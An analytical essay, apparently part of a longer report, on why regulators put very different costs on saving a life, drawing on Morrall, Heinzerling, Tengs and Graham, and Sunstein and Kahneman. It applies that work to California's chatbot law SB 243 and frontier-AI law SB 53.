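Anthropic defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies", based on a framework it had published in June. That framework called for fines that rise with a company's global revenue and for governments to be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. A significant risk need not be imminent, so the draft appears to set a higher bar than the framework. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address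 some of the other complaints, but the promised revision did not cover the threshold or the list of causes.

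## How much have regulators paid to save a life, and can the figures be trusted?

AI laws are too new for anyone to have counted the lives they save. The evidence that regulators treat similar harms inconsistently comes from older fields, such as car design, factory air and drinking water, where economists have compared rules since the 1980s. They found that some rules saved lives for $100,000 each, while some proposals would have spent billions per life saved. Lawyers who checked the calculations found many problems with them, though senators have more than once heard such figures cited as proof that regulation is irrational.

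### Morrall's table

John Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986) ranked 44 federal rules by cost per life saved. Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews new rules, and he wanted to compare new proposals with past decisions. He included every rule he could find that aimed to prevent deaths and had fairly complete estimates of risk, cost and benefit. Agencies had issued 26 of the 44, had rejected 8 and were still considering 10.

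The estimates were mostly forecasts that agencies had made before acting. Many rules also prevent injuries and damage, so Morrall subtracted benefits that had a money value from each rule's cost, and counted 50 hospital stays or two permanent disabilities as one death. He also changed some of the forecasts. When an agency relied on the highest in a range of risk estimates, he used a middle one or the one that looked most reliable. In 12 cases he substituted an estimate from a published study, and he often cut the assumed effectiveness of a safety rule from 100% to about 50%. He then discounted costs and lives at 10% a year, so a life saved next year counted about 9% less than a life saved now.

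Here are ten of his rows, in 1984 dollars. NHTSA regulates cars, OSHA workplaces, and the FDA food and drugs.

| Rule | Agency and year | Status in 1986 | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns | NHTSA, 1967 | Issued | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Airbags or automatic seat belts | NHTSA, 1984 | Issued | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Trihalomethanes in drinking water | EPA, 1979 | Issued | 322 | $300,000 |
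| Stronger car side doors | NHTSA, 1970 | Issued | 480 | $1.3 million |
| Asbestos at work | OSHA, 1972 | Issued | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Coke ovens | OSHA, 1976 | Issued | 31 | $61.8 million |
| Arsenic at work | OSHA, 1978 | Issued | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| The hormone DES in cattle feed | FDA, 1979 | Issued | 68 | $132 million |
| Arsenic from low-arsenic copper smelters | EPA, 1986 | Rejected | 0.09 | $764 million |
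| Formaldehyde at work | OSHA, 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Even among the issued rules, the most expensive cost about 1,300 times as much per life saved as the cheapest. The highest costs per life overall are so large mainly because those rules would have saved almost no one. By Morrall's figures, the formaldehyde proposal would have saved one person per century.

Four cheap rules on car design accounted for 75% of the 5,381 lives that the issued rules were supposed to save each year. The ten issued rules that cost more than $19 million per life accounted for about 200 of those lives, less than 4%.

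Morrall's most influential finding was that cancer rules cost far more per life saved than safety rules. Leaving out rejected rules, the median cancer rule cost $37.6 million per life saved, 75 times as much as the median safety rule, at $500,000. At those prices, $1 billion would save 27 people from cancer or 2,000 from accidents. This contradicted the advice of several economists, including Viscusi, that OSHA should shift its attention from safety to health. They had reasoned that employers already have better reasons to fix dangerous machines, because workers can see those but not carcinogens.

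Morrall was fairly careful in his claims. He compared his estimates of the cost per life saved with 16 studies of what people will pay to avoid risk, which valued a life at $400,000 to $9.7 million. He concluded that about half of the issued rules were worth their cost. He also warned that his figures were averages, which can hide large differences within a single rule. OSHA's proposal on explosive grain dust looked reasonable at $2.8 million per life, but most of the lives saved would be at large export grain elevators, while most of the cost would fall on small country ones.

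### What Heinzerling found behind the rows

In 1998 the law professor Lisa Heinzerling published an examination of Morrall's table, tracing many of its one-line entries back to the original documents. *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, a partly admiring reply by John Donohue, summarises her main findings. She found that Morrall's estimates were consistently less favourable to the rules than the agencies' own, and that he had not always documented them well. Several of the rules that looked worst had been withdrawn or never adopted because they cost too much. After allowing for these problems, Heinzerling counted 11 rules that cost more than they were worth, compared with Morrall's 22. When she also stopped discounting lives saved in the future, the number fell to 2.

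An estimate of what regulation costs can fairly leave out rules that were never issued, but the gap between accident and cancer rules remains large without them. Among the issued rules in Morrall's table, the median cost per life saved is $500,000 for the 12 safety rules and about $27 million, or 54 times as much, for the 14 cancer rules. Discounting affects the gap more, because an accident kills at once while a carcinogen may take decades.

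OSHA's 1997 limit on workers' exposure to methylene chloride, a solvent, illustrates the effect. According to OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, a chapter from a federal budget of the early 2000s, OSHA expected the rule to prevent 34 deaths a year at a net cost of $112 million in 2001 dollars. The cancers would have appeared an average of 20 years after exposure, so discounting the lives at a yearly rate r means dividing 34 by (1 + r)²⁰. OMB used 7%, and the other rows repeat its calculation at different rates.

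| Discount rate | Divide by | Lives counted per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Heinzerling's preference) | 1 | 34 | $3.3 million |
| 3% | 1.81 | 18.8 | $5.9 million |
| 7% (OMB) | 3.87 | 8.8 | $12.7 million |
| 10% (Morrall's rate in 1986) | 6.73 | 5.1 | $22.2 million |

The EPA valued a statistical life at about $6 million in those years. At that value, the rule comfortably passes a cost-benefit test without discounting, barely passes at a 3% discount rate, and fails at 7%. The science and the cost to employers are the same in every row. If the cancers took 40 years to appear, Morrall's rate would raise the cost to about $149 million per life saved.

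Counting life-years adds a further discount. OMB assumed that a worker who died of this cancer would lose 21.5 years, and it discounted each of those years too, which left 2.83 life-years per death. It counted 13.3 life-years for a 40-year-old killed on the road, almost five times as many.

Discounting could explain much of the gap Morrall found between cancer rules and safety rules. If all the cancers in his table came 20 years after exposure, removing the 10% discount rate would cut the cost per life saved of the issued cancer rules from 54 times that of the safety rules to about 8 times. With a 40-year delay, the gap would almost disappear. This calculation is rough because each disease has its own delay and some of the benefits of safer cars also arrive late.

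People also disagree about whether to discount lives at all. Morrall argued that discounting costs but not lives is absurd, because a rule that saves 100 people in ten years would then beat an equally expensive one that saves 99 today. OMB adds that waiting would then always be the better choice. Money that saves one life now could earn 7% interest for ten years and then save nearly two, and in ten years there would be the same reason to wait again.

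Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, replies that the cost of saving a life may rise as fast as the money grows, and that nobody can go back in ten years to clean the air people are breathing today. She also points out that at a constant discount rate of 5%, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

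Heinzerling's replies are more convincing against a high discount rate than against discounting at all. The argument about waiting requires costs and lives to be discounted at the same rate, but that rate could be low. Donohue roughly agrees. He thinks 10% was too high and zero is wrong, and that Heinzerling's table exaggerates the merits of regulation as much as Morrall's exaggerates its faults. Agencies have at least become more consistent with one another about discounting, according to Viscusi's later review of their analyses.

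In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) answered that most of the specific criticisms rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He also extended the work to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001, which removed the objection about rules that never took effect. The cost per life saved again varied widely, and rules to prevent accidents and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules to prevent cancer.

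### Sixty thousand lives a year

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues, covered far more than federal rules. It collected published estimates for 587 measures, including vaccinations, smoke alarms, advice from doctors and limits on pollution, and converted them as far as possible to a net cost per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The estimates ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

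The list contains fewer than 587 separate measures, because some appear once for each analyst who studied them. Heinzerling gives two examples in which the estimates differ by a factor of about 20. The estimates for banning a type of foam insulation were $11,000 and $220,000 per life-year, and those for controlling arsenic from glass factories were $2.3 million and $51 million.

Tengs and Graham then asked how many more people the same money could save. They took 185 of the measures for which they had national data, and estimated current spending by asking experts what share of the people who could benefit from each measure received it in 1992. They then moved the money on paper from measures that saved few life-years per dollar to those that saved many, and found that this could save 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of people and keep $31.1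 billion. This reallocation applies the equal-marginal rule to a whole country, and Graham called the failure to follow that rule "statistical murder".

Heinzerling checked the environmental measures, which made up 90 of the 185. EPA had implemented only 11 of them. It had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, and a court had struck down its bans on 21 asbestos products. Money that nobody is spending can't be redirected to save lives, so it matters a great deal whether the calculation counted these measures as implemented.

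Tengs answered that the study had assumed no implementation for 20 of the 185. Even if all 20 were environmental, the study treated 59 measures that EPA never put into force as at least partly in use. Tengs said that, according to the experts she and Graham had interviewed, such controls "might nevertheless have some percent implementation". Some companies may well have cut their pollution voluntarily, but it's hard to believe that many chose the most expensive controls, which brought them little benefit. The study doesn't list which measures it counted as implemented, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 60,200 depends on spending that never happened.

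The sample is also narrow. Of the 90 environmental measures, 81 fell under two legal provisions that were defunct, formally or in practice, by the time Heinzerling wrote. The study also left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature, and preventing these is among the main reasons for environmental rules.

Graham told a Senate committee that "a smarter regulatory system" could save the 60,000 lives. But more than half of the gain came from medicine, such as doctors advising patients to stop smoking, and moving money within EPA would have produced less than 2% of it. Tengs herself said that the work was not an analysis of regulation and that describing it as one was a misrepresentation.

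Richard Parker, a law professor writing for the Center for American Progress, found that two of the 185 measures accounted for two-thirds of the extra lives, and nine accounted for 95%. The other 176 accounted for about 3,000 of the 60,000 lives. If the estimates for the top nine are right, the country was missing some very good opportunities, but that is different from a general misallocation across hundreds of programmes.

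### The price at which EPA stopped

Another way to study consistency is to look at the options an agency rejected as well as those it chose. If EPA bans one product at a cost of $40 million per cancer prevented but leaves another alone because a ban would cost $60 million per cancer, the highest cost it will accept is probably between the two. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) estimated such limits for three groups of decisions about carcinogens. They used EPA's forecasts uncorrected because they wanted to know what officials believed when they made the decisions. The complaint that Morrall and Tengs counted unissued rules doesn't apply to this study, because the rejected options were necessary to locate the limits.

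EPA considered banning 39 asbestos products and had full estimates for 31 of them. Van Houtven and Cropper let M be the number of cancers a ban would prevent and C its cost in millions of dollars. They assumed that EPA was more likely to ban a product the higher the value of aM + bC, where b is negative because cost counts against a ban. The two terms cancel when C/M equals −a/b, which is the most EPA would pay to prevent one cancer. Fitting the model to EPA's actual decisions gave 4.85 for a and −0.099 for b, so the limit was about $49 million in 1989 dollars. The model predicted 87% of the decisions correctly.

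At the time, workers in risky jobs accepted danger for pay that implied a value of about $5 million per statistical life. EPA was willing to spend roughly ten times as much.

The implied value of preventing a cancer from pesticides depended on who was at risk. EPA's decisions on 245 uses of pesticides on food crops implied a value of $51.5 million per cancer prevented among the workers who applied them, though with a large margin of error. For people who ate the food, the implied value was never above $100,000. This may be because officials distrusted the forecasts for consumers. EPA had calculated that one fungicide on macadamia nuts caused 200 cancers a year, but it had assumed that the residue stayed at the legal maximum until someone ate the nuts, and most of the residue disappears before then.

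For toxic air pollutants, the law told EPA to protect health without considering costs, but its decisions show that it did consider them, with a limit of about $15 million per cancer prevented. In 1987 a federal court ordered EPA to ignore costs wherever the risk to the most exposed person was unacceptably high. After that, costs no longer had a measurable effect on decisions where this person's lifetime risk was above 1 in 10,000, and the average value implied by the new standards rose to around $200 million per cancer prevented.

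Within about 15 years, EPA therefore put widely different values on preventing the same disease. The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, because in two of the three groups they come from a few dozen decisions, and because EPA assumed that every substitute for asbestos or a pesticide was harmless.

### Parker, Hahn and the missing benefits

In *Grading the Government*, Parker also criticised what he calls regulatory scorecards, which summarise many rules in a few columns of numbers. He examined Morrall's table, the estimate of 60,000 lives and a study by the economist Robert Hahn. He concluded that all three relied on undisclosed data and calculations that nobody else could repeat, used biased samples of rules, left out all unquantified benefits and hid large uncertainties. Morrall, for example, had never named the studies behind his 12 substitutions.

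In *Regulatory Reform* (1999), Hahn tried to avoid Morrall's problem by using the government's own figures. He found that over half of major rules since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test, and that rules against accidents were more efficient than rules against cancer. But when Parker obtained the spreadsheet, he found that 41 of its 136 rules had a benefit of zero, including one that required companies to plan for large oil spills and another that protected 3.9 million farm workers from pesticide poisoning. Hahn had entered a zero when an agency gave no figure his method could use, even though the agency had not said the rule was useless.

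Hahn defended the conclusions by showing that in most regulatory analyses, plausible changes to the discount rate and the value of a statistical life don't alter whether benefits exceed costs. This answers the complaint about discounting well, and it suggests that cases like methylene chloride, where the discount rate decides the result, may be the exception. It doesn't resolve the problem with the oil spills, because a benefit of zero remains zero at any discount rate.

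Graham, who had spent five years running the part of OMB that reviews rules, defended cost-benefit analysis in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* against the charge that it is biased against regulation. He found no evidence that agencies' forecasts of lives saved were systematically too high or too low, though some were very inaccurate. In 1984 the Department of Transportation predicted that airbags would save 9,000 people a year once every car had them, but the real number was about a third of that. Morrall's table lists only 1,850 for the 1984 rule, which looks too low by comparison, although that rule also allowed automatic belts instead of airbags. Benefits have also been seriously underestimated. Scientists used to think that low levels of ozone only made people ill, and later found that they may also kill.

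Graham also shows how much uncertainty a single cost-per-life figure can hide. His example is the EPA rule that cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of about $210 million a year. He varied the number of lives saved from 5.5 to 112 a year, the delay before death from none to 40 years, and the discount rate from 2% to 7%. With 112 lives and no delay, the rule costs $1.9 million per life saved. With 5.5 lives, a 40-year delay and a 7% rate, it costs about $570 million. In 2,500 simulations that also varied the monetary value of a life and included non-fatal illness, benefits exceeded costs 64% of the time.

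Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, was not persuaded by such defences. He replied that the errors are inherent in any purely numerical scorecard and too large to dismiss as harmless, so economists should abandon the format. He wanted better analysis of individual rules, rather than less. Hahn also thought that agencies' analyses were generally poor, but he and Parker disagreed more about whether anything can be learned by adding up flawed analyses.

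### Has the spread lasted?

In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to weigh costs against benefits where the law allowed. Morrall found that the variance in cost per life saved was a third as large among rules issued after the order as among those issued before it.

OMB has published its own rankings, which it calls league tables. In 1992 it ranked 50 rules, which cost from several hundred thousand dollars to billions of dollars per life saved. The later budget chapter covered ten rules from 1995 to 2000. Two saved more money than they cost. The rest cost from about $665,000 per life saved, for a rule on head protection in cars, to $12.7 million, about 19 times as much, for a rule on methylene chloride. That range is far narrower than the factor of 1,300 in Morrall's table.

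Ten rules are too few to prove that regulators had become more consistent, and OMB chose these because their analyses contained enough information to rank them. It also had to leave one rule more or less unranked, EPA's limit on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The limit might prevent as many as 513 deaths from bladder cancer a year, or none if the by-products don't cause the disease, and OMB gave the cost per life saved as anything from less than zero to infinity. Although the table was made for comparison, OMB discounted life-years at 5% for EPA's rules and mostly at 7% for the others, because EPA had its own practice.

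Nobody seems to have published a table as broad as Morrall's since 2003. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, compared nine recent EPA air rules and some other policies with a cutoff of $99.3 million per life saved. The cutoff rests on the idea that rules make people slightly poorer, and poorer people spend less on their own health and safety, so a rule that costs more than the cutoff per life saved can be expected to kill more people than it saves. This is a much more lenient test than the government's usual value of a statistical life, because a rule could cost seven times that value per life saved and still pass.

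New tables of cost per life saved are hard to make because most federal regulations come without quantitative estimates of costs or benefits (McLaughlin and Mulligan 2020, *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*). Even fewer estimates may be available now that EPA no longer puts a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Large differences in cost per life saved may well remain, but the recent evidence is too thin to show whether they are closer to 19 times or to 1,300.

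### How much of the variation is real

Two analysts' estimates of the same measure's cost per life saved could differ by a factor of 20. A difference of that size between two rules in a league table may therefore come from the analysts rather than the rules, and the order of neighbouring rows means very little.

Some differences are too large for discounting to explain. Among the issued cancer rules that Morrall lists, restricting DES in cattle feed cost 440 times as much per life saved as limiting trihalomethanes in water. Discounting at 10% would account for that only if the cancers from DES arrived more than 60 years later than those from trihalomethanes.

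The asbestos figures that Van Houtven and Cropper reproduce are even easier to compare, because EPA estimated them all in the same way for a single substance. EPA banned 21 products for which it had complete estimates. Fourteen of the bans cost less than $7 million per cancer prevented. Together they cost $49 million and prevented 186 cancers, most of them from brake linings. The other seven bans cost $481 million and prevented 15 cancers. About 90% of the money therefore went to bans that prevented 7% of the cancers, and EPA could see this in its own table when it made the decision.

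The cost per cancer prevented can be misleading without the total cost. The ban on asbestos in automatic transmission parts cost $500 million per cancer prevented, which Van Houtven and Cropper note could have made EPA look bad in an OMB ranking, but its total cost was only $200,000. The ban on asbestos cement pipe cost less per cancer prevented, at $45 million, but wasted far more money because its total cost was $179 million. The average for all 21 bans was $2.6 million per cancer prevented, which would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so looking only at the average would have hidden the problem.

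The contrast between accidents and cancer is probably also real, since it appears in Morrall's work, in Hahn's and in OMB's ten rules. Its size is much less certain, and could be fiftyfold or fairly small depending on how long the cancers take to develop and how heavily one discounts the delay.

None of this shows that regulation as a whole costs too much. Graham reports that for 134 major rules issued between 1992 and 2006, forecast benefits exceeded costs by more than 300%, and that they exceeded costs in every year. A set of rules can be very worthwhile overall and still include some that are very poor value. A government also can't tell from the tables whether to weaken its expensive rules or add more cheap ones. Morrall wanted reformers to consider both, and specifically raised the possibility of increasing safety regulation.

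The tables also can't show that an expensive rule causes deaths elsewhere, since nobody has to spend the money saved by dropping it on a better rule. Parker writes that spending too much on a small risk may be wasteful, but it "isn't killing anyone." He notes that Americans spent $36 billion a year on lotteries and $92 billion on alcohol, and that moving some of this money into campaigns against smoking might save lives too.

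## Why do rules for similar harms diverge?

EPA's pesticide decisions implied a far higher value for preventing a cancer in a farm worker than in someone who ate the crop, though nobody at the agency seems to have chosen those values. Scholars have offered two main explanations for results like this. One is that people compare a harm with others of its kind and rarely with other kinds of harm. The other is that separate agencies and committees make the decisions, each under its own statute. California's laws on companion chatbots and frontier models, which legislators passed in the same month, provide a way to compare the two explanations.

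### Judging one case at a time

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001) that people judge how outrageous a harm is by comparing it with others of its kind. Most people would similarly call an eagle large and a cabin small, although any cabin is bigger than any eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. A fraud can seem dreadful compared with other frauds, while an injury seems mild compared with other injuries. People who set penalties for one kind of harm at a time can therefore produce penalties that they would reject if they saw them all together.

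The team tested this on 1,035 people in Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Each participant judged one lawsuit alone, then read about a second and compared the two. One lawsuit in each pair involved a physical injury and the other a financial loss. In one pair, the first lawsuit concerned a child who needed hospital treatment after a childproof cap failed, and the second concerned a company that sold repainted cars as new. The defendant was always a company with annual profits of about $150 million that already owed the plaintiff $500,000 in compensation. Participants decided on punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish the defendant. Two-thirds answered in dollars and the rest on a scale of severity.

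Participants awarded a median of $1 million for an injury, averaged over the three injury cases, when they read about it first, and $2.25 million when they read about it after a financial case. Awards for financial losses did not change significantly. The same pattern appeared on the severity scale and in questions about good causes. People offered more money for a human health programme, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers, if they had first considered an environmental one, such as protecting dolphin breeding grounds.

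The experiment shows that comparison changes people's judgements, but not that it always improves them. Sunstein and his colleagues warn that lawyers could choose comparisons to push an award up or down. Setting punitive damages also means putting a figure on anger at a wrongdoer, which is different from deciding how much to spend on preventing accidents.

Awards in real courts offer some support for the theory. *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2002) describes a study in which Theodore Eisenberg and two colleagues compared awards by juries, who see one case, with awards by judges, who see many. Juries set punitive damages at about the same ratio to compensation whether or not anyone had suffered a bodily injury, while judges set a much higher ratio in injury cases. That fits the theory if judges compare cases across categories, though Sunstein and his colleagues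 know of no direct evidence that they do.

Money causes a second problem. People may agree on how bad an act was without having any natural way to turn that into dollars. In an earlier study of 28 invented cases, the team found that a simple formula predicted punitive awards quite accurately:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the act × severity of the harm × translation factor

Suppose one jury rates an injury case at 5 for outrageousness and 6 for severity, for a product of 30. At $50,000 per point, it awards $1.5 million. Another jury rates a fraud case at 5 and 3, for a product of 15, but awards $200,000 per point, or $3 million. The fraudster pays twice as much even if both juries would agree that the injury was twice as bad. In the team's experiments, mock juries' awards for the same case sometimes differed by a factor of 100 or more.

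The psychology may also explain why Morrall's table of costs per life saved became so influential. Sunstein and his colleagues suggest that the table put separate programmes into a single category, government efforts to save lives, and people quickly notice inconsistency within a category.

### Fines for birds and fines for factories

Sunstein and colleagues then looked at federal fines. A serious breach of workplace safety rules carried a fine of up to $7,000, while illegally importing a wild bird carried one of up to $25,000. Within each field, worse breaches mostly carried higher fines, but they doubted that the public would support the pattern across fields. They attributed this pattern mainly to the difficulty of translating disapproval into dollars, and partly to lobbying and the division of work among committees.

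Coglianese (2002), in *Bounded Evaluation*, showed that this comparison was misleading. The bird law's $25,000 maximum applied to people who knew they were breaking the law or who imported birds as a business. With similar offenders side by side, the workplace fines are higher:

| Type of breach | Workplace safety | Wild bird imports |
|---|---|---|
| Wilful or knowing | Up to $70,000 | Up to $25,000 |
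| Other | Up to $7,000 | Up to $500 |

Fines are also a small part of what an unsafe workplace costs its owner. Coglianese cites estimates that federal workplace safety fines totaled at most about $25 million a year, while employers paid more than $20 billion in workers' compensation premiums and $70 billion in extra wages for dangerous work. A regulator could also close a dangerous factory. Bird importers faced nothing comparable. He concludes that people who look for inconsistency focus as narrowly as everyone else, because they compare rules on one dimension and miss others that might justify the difference.

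In their reply, Sunstein and colleagues accepted that such factors matter but doubted that legislators had weighed them. For example, the laws protecting African elephants and bald eagles carry the same maximum fine, though there is no obvious reason why the two offences should be equally easy to detect. This answer is reasonable, but it is weaker than the original paper's claim because it suggests that nobody checked whether the fines were consistent but doesn't show that they are inconsistent.

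### Many agencies and many committees

Coglianese's own explanation begins with how American government divides its work. At the time, at least a dozen federal agencies shared responsibility for food safety, under 35 or more statutes. By some estimates, as many as 90 congressional committees and subcommittees oversaw EPA. Different majorities had written the statutes in different years, often in response to crises in the news. Few people in Washington worked across several fields.

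Rules could therefore be inconsistent even if nobody's thinking were biased. An official who sees that another agency could save more lives with the same money usually can't transfer the money or rewrite that agency's statute. Sunstein and colleagues similarly write that officials who concern themselves with matters outside their jurisdiction risk accusations of poaching.

Coglianese adds that a group can decide inconsistently even when its members don't. Suppose three legislators rank three dangers from AI:

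| Legislator | First priority | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chatbot suicides | Cyberattacks | Biased hiring |
| B | Cyberattacks | Biased hiring | Chatbot suicides |
| C | Biased hiring | Chatbot suicides | Cyberattacks |

Suppose three voters rank the harms AI could cause. Two put suicides above cyberattacks, two put cyberattacks above biased hiring, and two put biased hiring above suicides. The majority's ranking is circular, so the harm that gets the most attention depends on the order in which they vote on the pairs.

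The psychological and institutional explanations are compatible, and supporters of each accept much of the other. The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. Showing officials a table of all the rules could help a good deal if the problem is narrow thinking, but if the problem is the division of powers, they may understand the table and still be unable to act on it. The table is also hard to produce, because separate agencies collect different data and use different methods. Coglianese also sees advantages in divided authority, since specialists may design better rules for their own field and competition between agencies may encourage new ideas.

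### Whether a wider view is better

Kelman, in *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, agreed that context changes people's judgements but denied that a wider context always improves them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wrote, parents whose child had cheated at school tended to dismiss it as nothing compared with terrorism. He regarded this as a kind of temporary madness. People who say "It's not cancer" about nearly all misfortunes have lost some of their ability to respond to them.

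Kelman also noted that if different juries feel the same outrage but award different sums, the system is uneven, but no individual juror has contradicted himself. The very different awards by mock juries are therefore not evidence that people would reverse their own judgements. The Texas experiment is better evidence of such reversals.

Sunstein and colleagues replied that they had never called judgements within a category irrational, or said that a global view was always best. They wanted to correct only the most conspicuous anomalies, and would accept some inconsistency if the alternative was a consistent set of unjust awards. They and Kelman therefore disagree little in principle. But Kelman's warning matters in practice for AI policy, because the widest comparison includes disasters that kill millions. Any single death looks negligible next to those, so a regulator who always made that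 comparison might never address chatbots.

### What courts and regulators pay for a death

Courts and regulators assign very different dollar values to deaths caused by carelessness. In *Dollars and Death*, Posner and Sunstein (2004) compared court awards from 2001, the values of a statistical life that federal agencies had recently used, and payments from the fund Congress set up for families of September 11 victims.

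| Source of the figure | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court awards | $3.8 million | $961,000 | $705 to $120 million |
| September 11 fund | $2.0 million | $1.7 million | $250,000 to $7.1 million |
| Federal agencies | $5.4 million | $5.9 million | $3 million to $6.5 million |

Courts and agencies put different dollar values on a death partly because they measure different losses. Most state courts counted what the survivors had lost, such as income and companionship, and only five states allowed damages for the victim's own loss of life. Agencies valued the victim's life and ignored the family's loss. A court that counted only lost financial support would award very little for a child, who supports nobody, though juries often found ways to award more.

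Posner and Sunstein explain the divergence more by when courts and regulators make their decisions than by their different purposes. They find it much too simple to say that courts exist to compensate people and regulators to deter harm, since the threat of a lawsuit is also supposed to deter. A court decides after the harm has happened to a known victim, using detailed evidence about that person's life, and few people ever see the overall pattern of awards. An agency has to choose an average for a whole population in advance. Because its choice is public and applies to everyone at once, a lower value for poor people would cause an outcry, although courts routinely award less when a poor person dies.

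The September 11 fund is a useful test because it combined the two settings. Congress told it to follow the principles that courts use, but it had to pay 2,878 families at about the same time. Many people objected to paying the families of investment bankers far more than those of firefighters, and the fund narrowed the gap. Its largest payment was about 28 times its smallest, while the largest court award was about 170,000 times the smallest. The court cases also varied much more in their facts, so the setting can't explain the whole difference.

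This matters for companion chatbots because SB 243 relies largely on private lawsuits. The amount a company pays for a teenager's death may therefore have little relation to the value a federal agency would place on a life when designing a rule to prevent such deaths.

### What prompted California's two laws

Particular deaths strongly influenced SB 243. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide, campaigned for the bill. According to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, she held a press conference with him and testified at several hearings. She spoke to an Assembly committee on 8 July 2025, according to *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). Padilla's office later cited the death of Adam Raine too. Legislators also worried about chatbots more generally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's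 *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, describes chatbots that learn intimate details about their users and that millions of people treat as friends.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* lists an association of child psychiatrists in support of the bill and technology trade groups, including TechNet, in opposition. Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reported that industry groups warned the bill would violate free speech. The version the committee reviewed required regular independent audits and steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but the final law requires neither. Industry pressure is a likely reason, but this is an inference from the timing and the opposition.

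SB 53 began with warnings from experts. Its predecessor, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harms that many of them had predicted, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of experts, whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to provide such an analysis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in January 2025, already stated that it might include the group's findings, although the group did not publish its final report until June. The findings at the start of the finished law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also cite the group.

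Companies' existing practices also shaped the bill. Senator Wiener's office says SB 53 turns several developers' voluntary commitments into law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the bill a pared-down successor to the one Newsom vetoed. Wiener probably kept the demands modest to avoid a second veto, though this too is an inference.

Separate committees are a poor explanation for why California wrote such different laws. The Assembly's privacy committee examined both bills within about two months, and the final Senate analysis, *SB 243*, lists Wiener among the senators who voted for the chatbot bill. These legislators could have asked why 60 suicides should count under one law and not the other. The psychological account fits better, because each bill's idea of a comparable harm seems to come from the events that prompted it.

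The official digests offer a little more evidence for that. The digest in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) opens with an existing law against the cyberbullying of minors on social media, while the one for SB 53 opens with a law on disclosing training data. Lawyers write these digests by convention, so they show only which laws the drafters treated as related. The legislators may have had other reasons for keeping the subjects apart.

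Institutions explain more about the form the laws took. The governor's veto helps explain why SB 53 is so light. Existing state offices also determined where information goes, with chatbot operators reporting to the Office of Suicide Prevention and frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services. As a result, neither office will automatically see the whole range of deaths linked to AI. This division may also reinforce itself as new bills build on existing laws. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) presents that year's bill on chatbots and children as building on SB 243. The Senate had already passed the new bill 39–0.

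The remedies fit Posner and Sunstein's contrast between looking back and looking ahead. Legislators who had heard from a bereaved mother let injured people sue, while those who had heard about disasters that hadn't happened asked companies for plans and reports. The difference could also make sense in Coglianese's terms, because a chatbot company can readily refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, but there was no agreed standard for preventing an AI-assisted pandemic.

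It is harder to justify leaving out an accident in which an AI agent kills 60 hospital patients by setting their drug pumps wrongly. Planning for that accident is no less useful than planning for a cyberattack. The most likely explanation is that in 2025 there was no bereaved family to testify about such an accident, and the experts did not emphasize it in their warnings.

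## Which differences between harms justify different rules?

California gives a chatbot's victim and an AI agent's victim different legal protection. There could be a good reason for this, though legislators may never have considered it. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2025) lists features that affect whether people accept a risk. He regards some, such as whether a person took the risk voluntarily and who benefits, as legitimate ethical concerns. Others, such as how familiar or visible the risk is, may be irrational or even immoral grounds for a decision.

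A difference between two harms can affect how much a government should spend to prevent each death, what kind of rule makes sense, and who should have to follow it. Most of the usual reasons for treating harms unequally are much better reasons for a different kind of rule than for a different value of a statistical life.

### Consent

A skier who knows the danger and goes anyway has weighed it against the pleasure, and a government that bans skiing overrides that judgement. Someone who breathes a factory's fumes never had the chance to make such a judgement. Van de Poel notes a common principle in medicine that a risk is acceptable if the person exposed to it agreed voluntarily and knew the risks and benefits.

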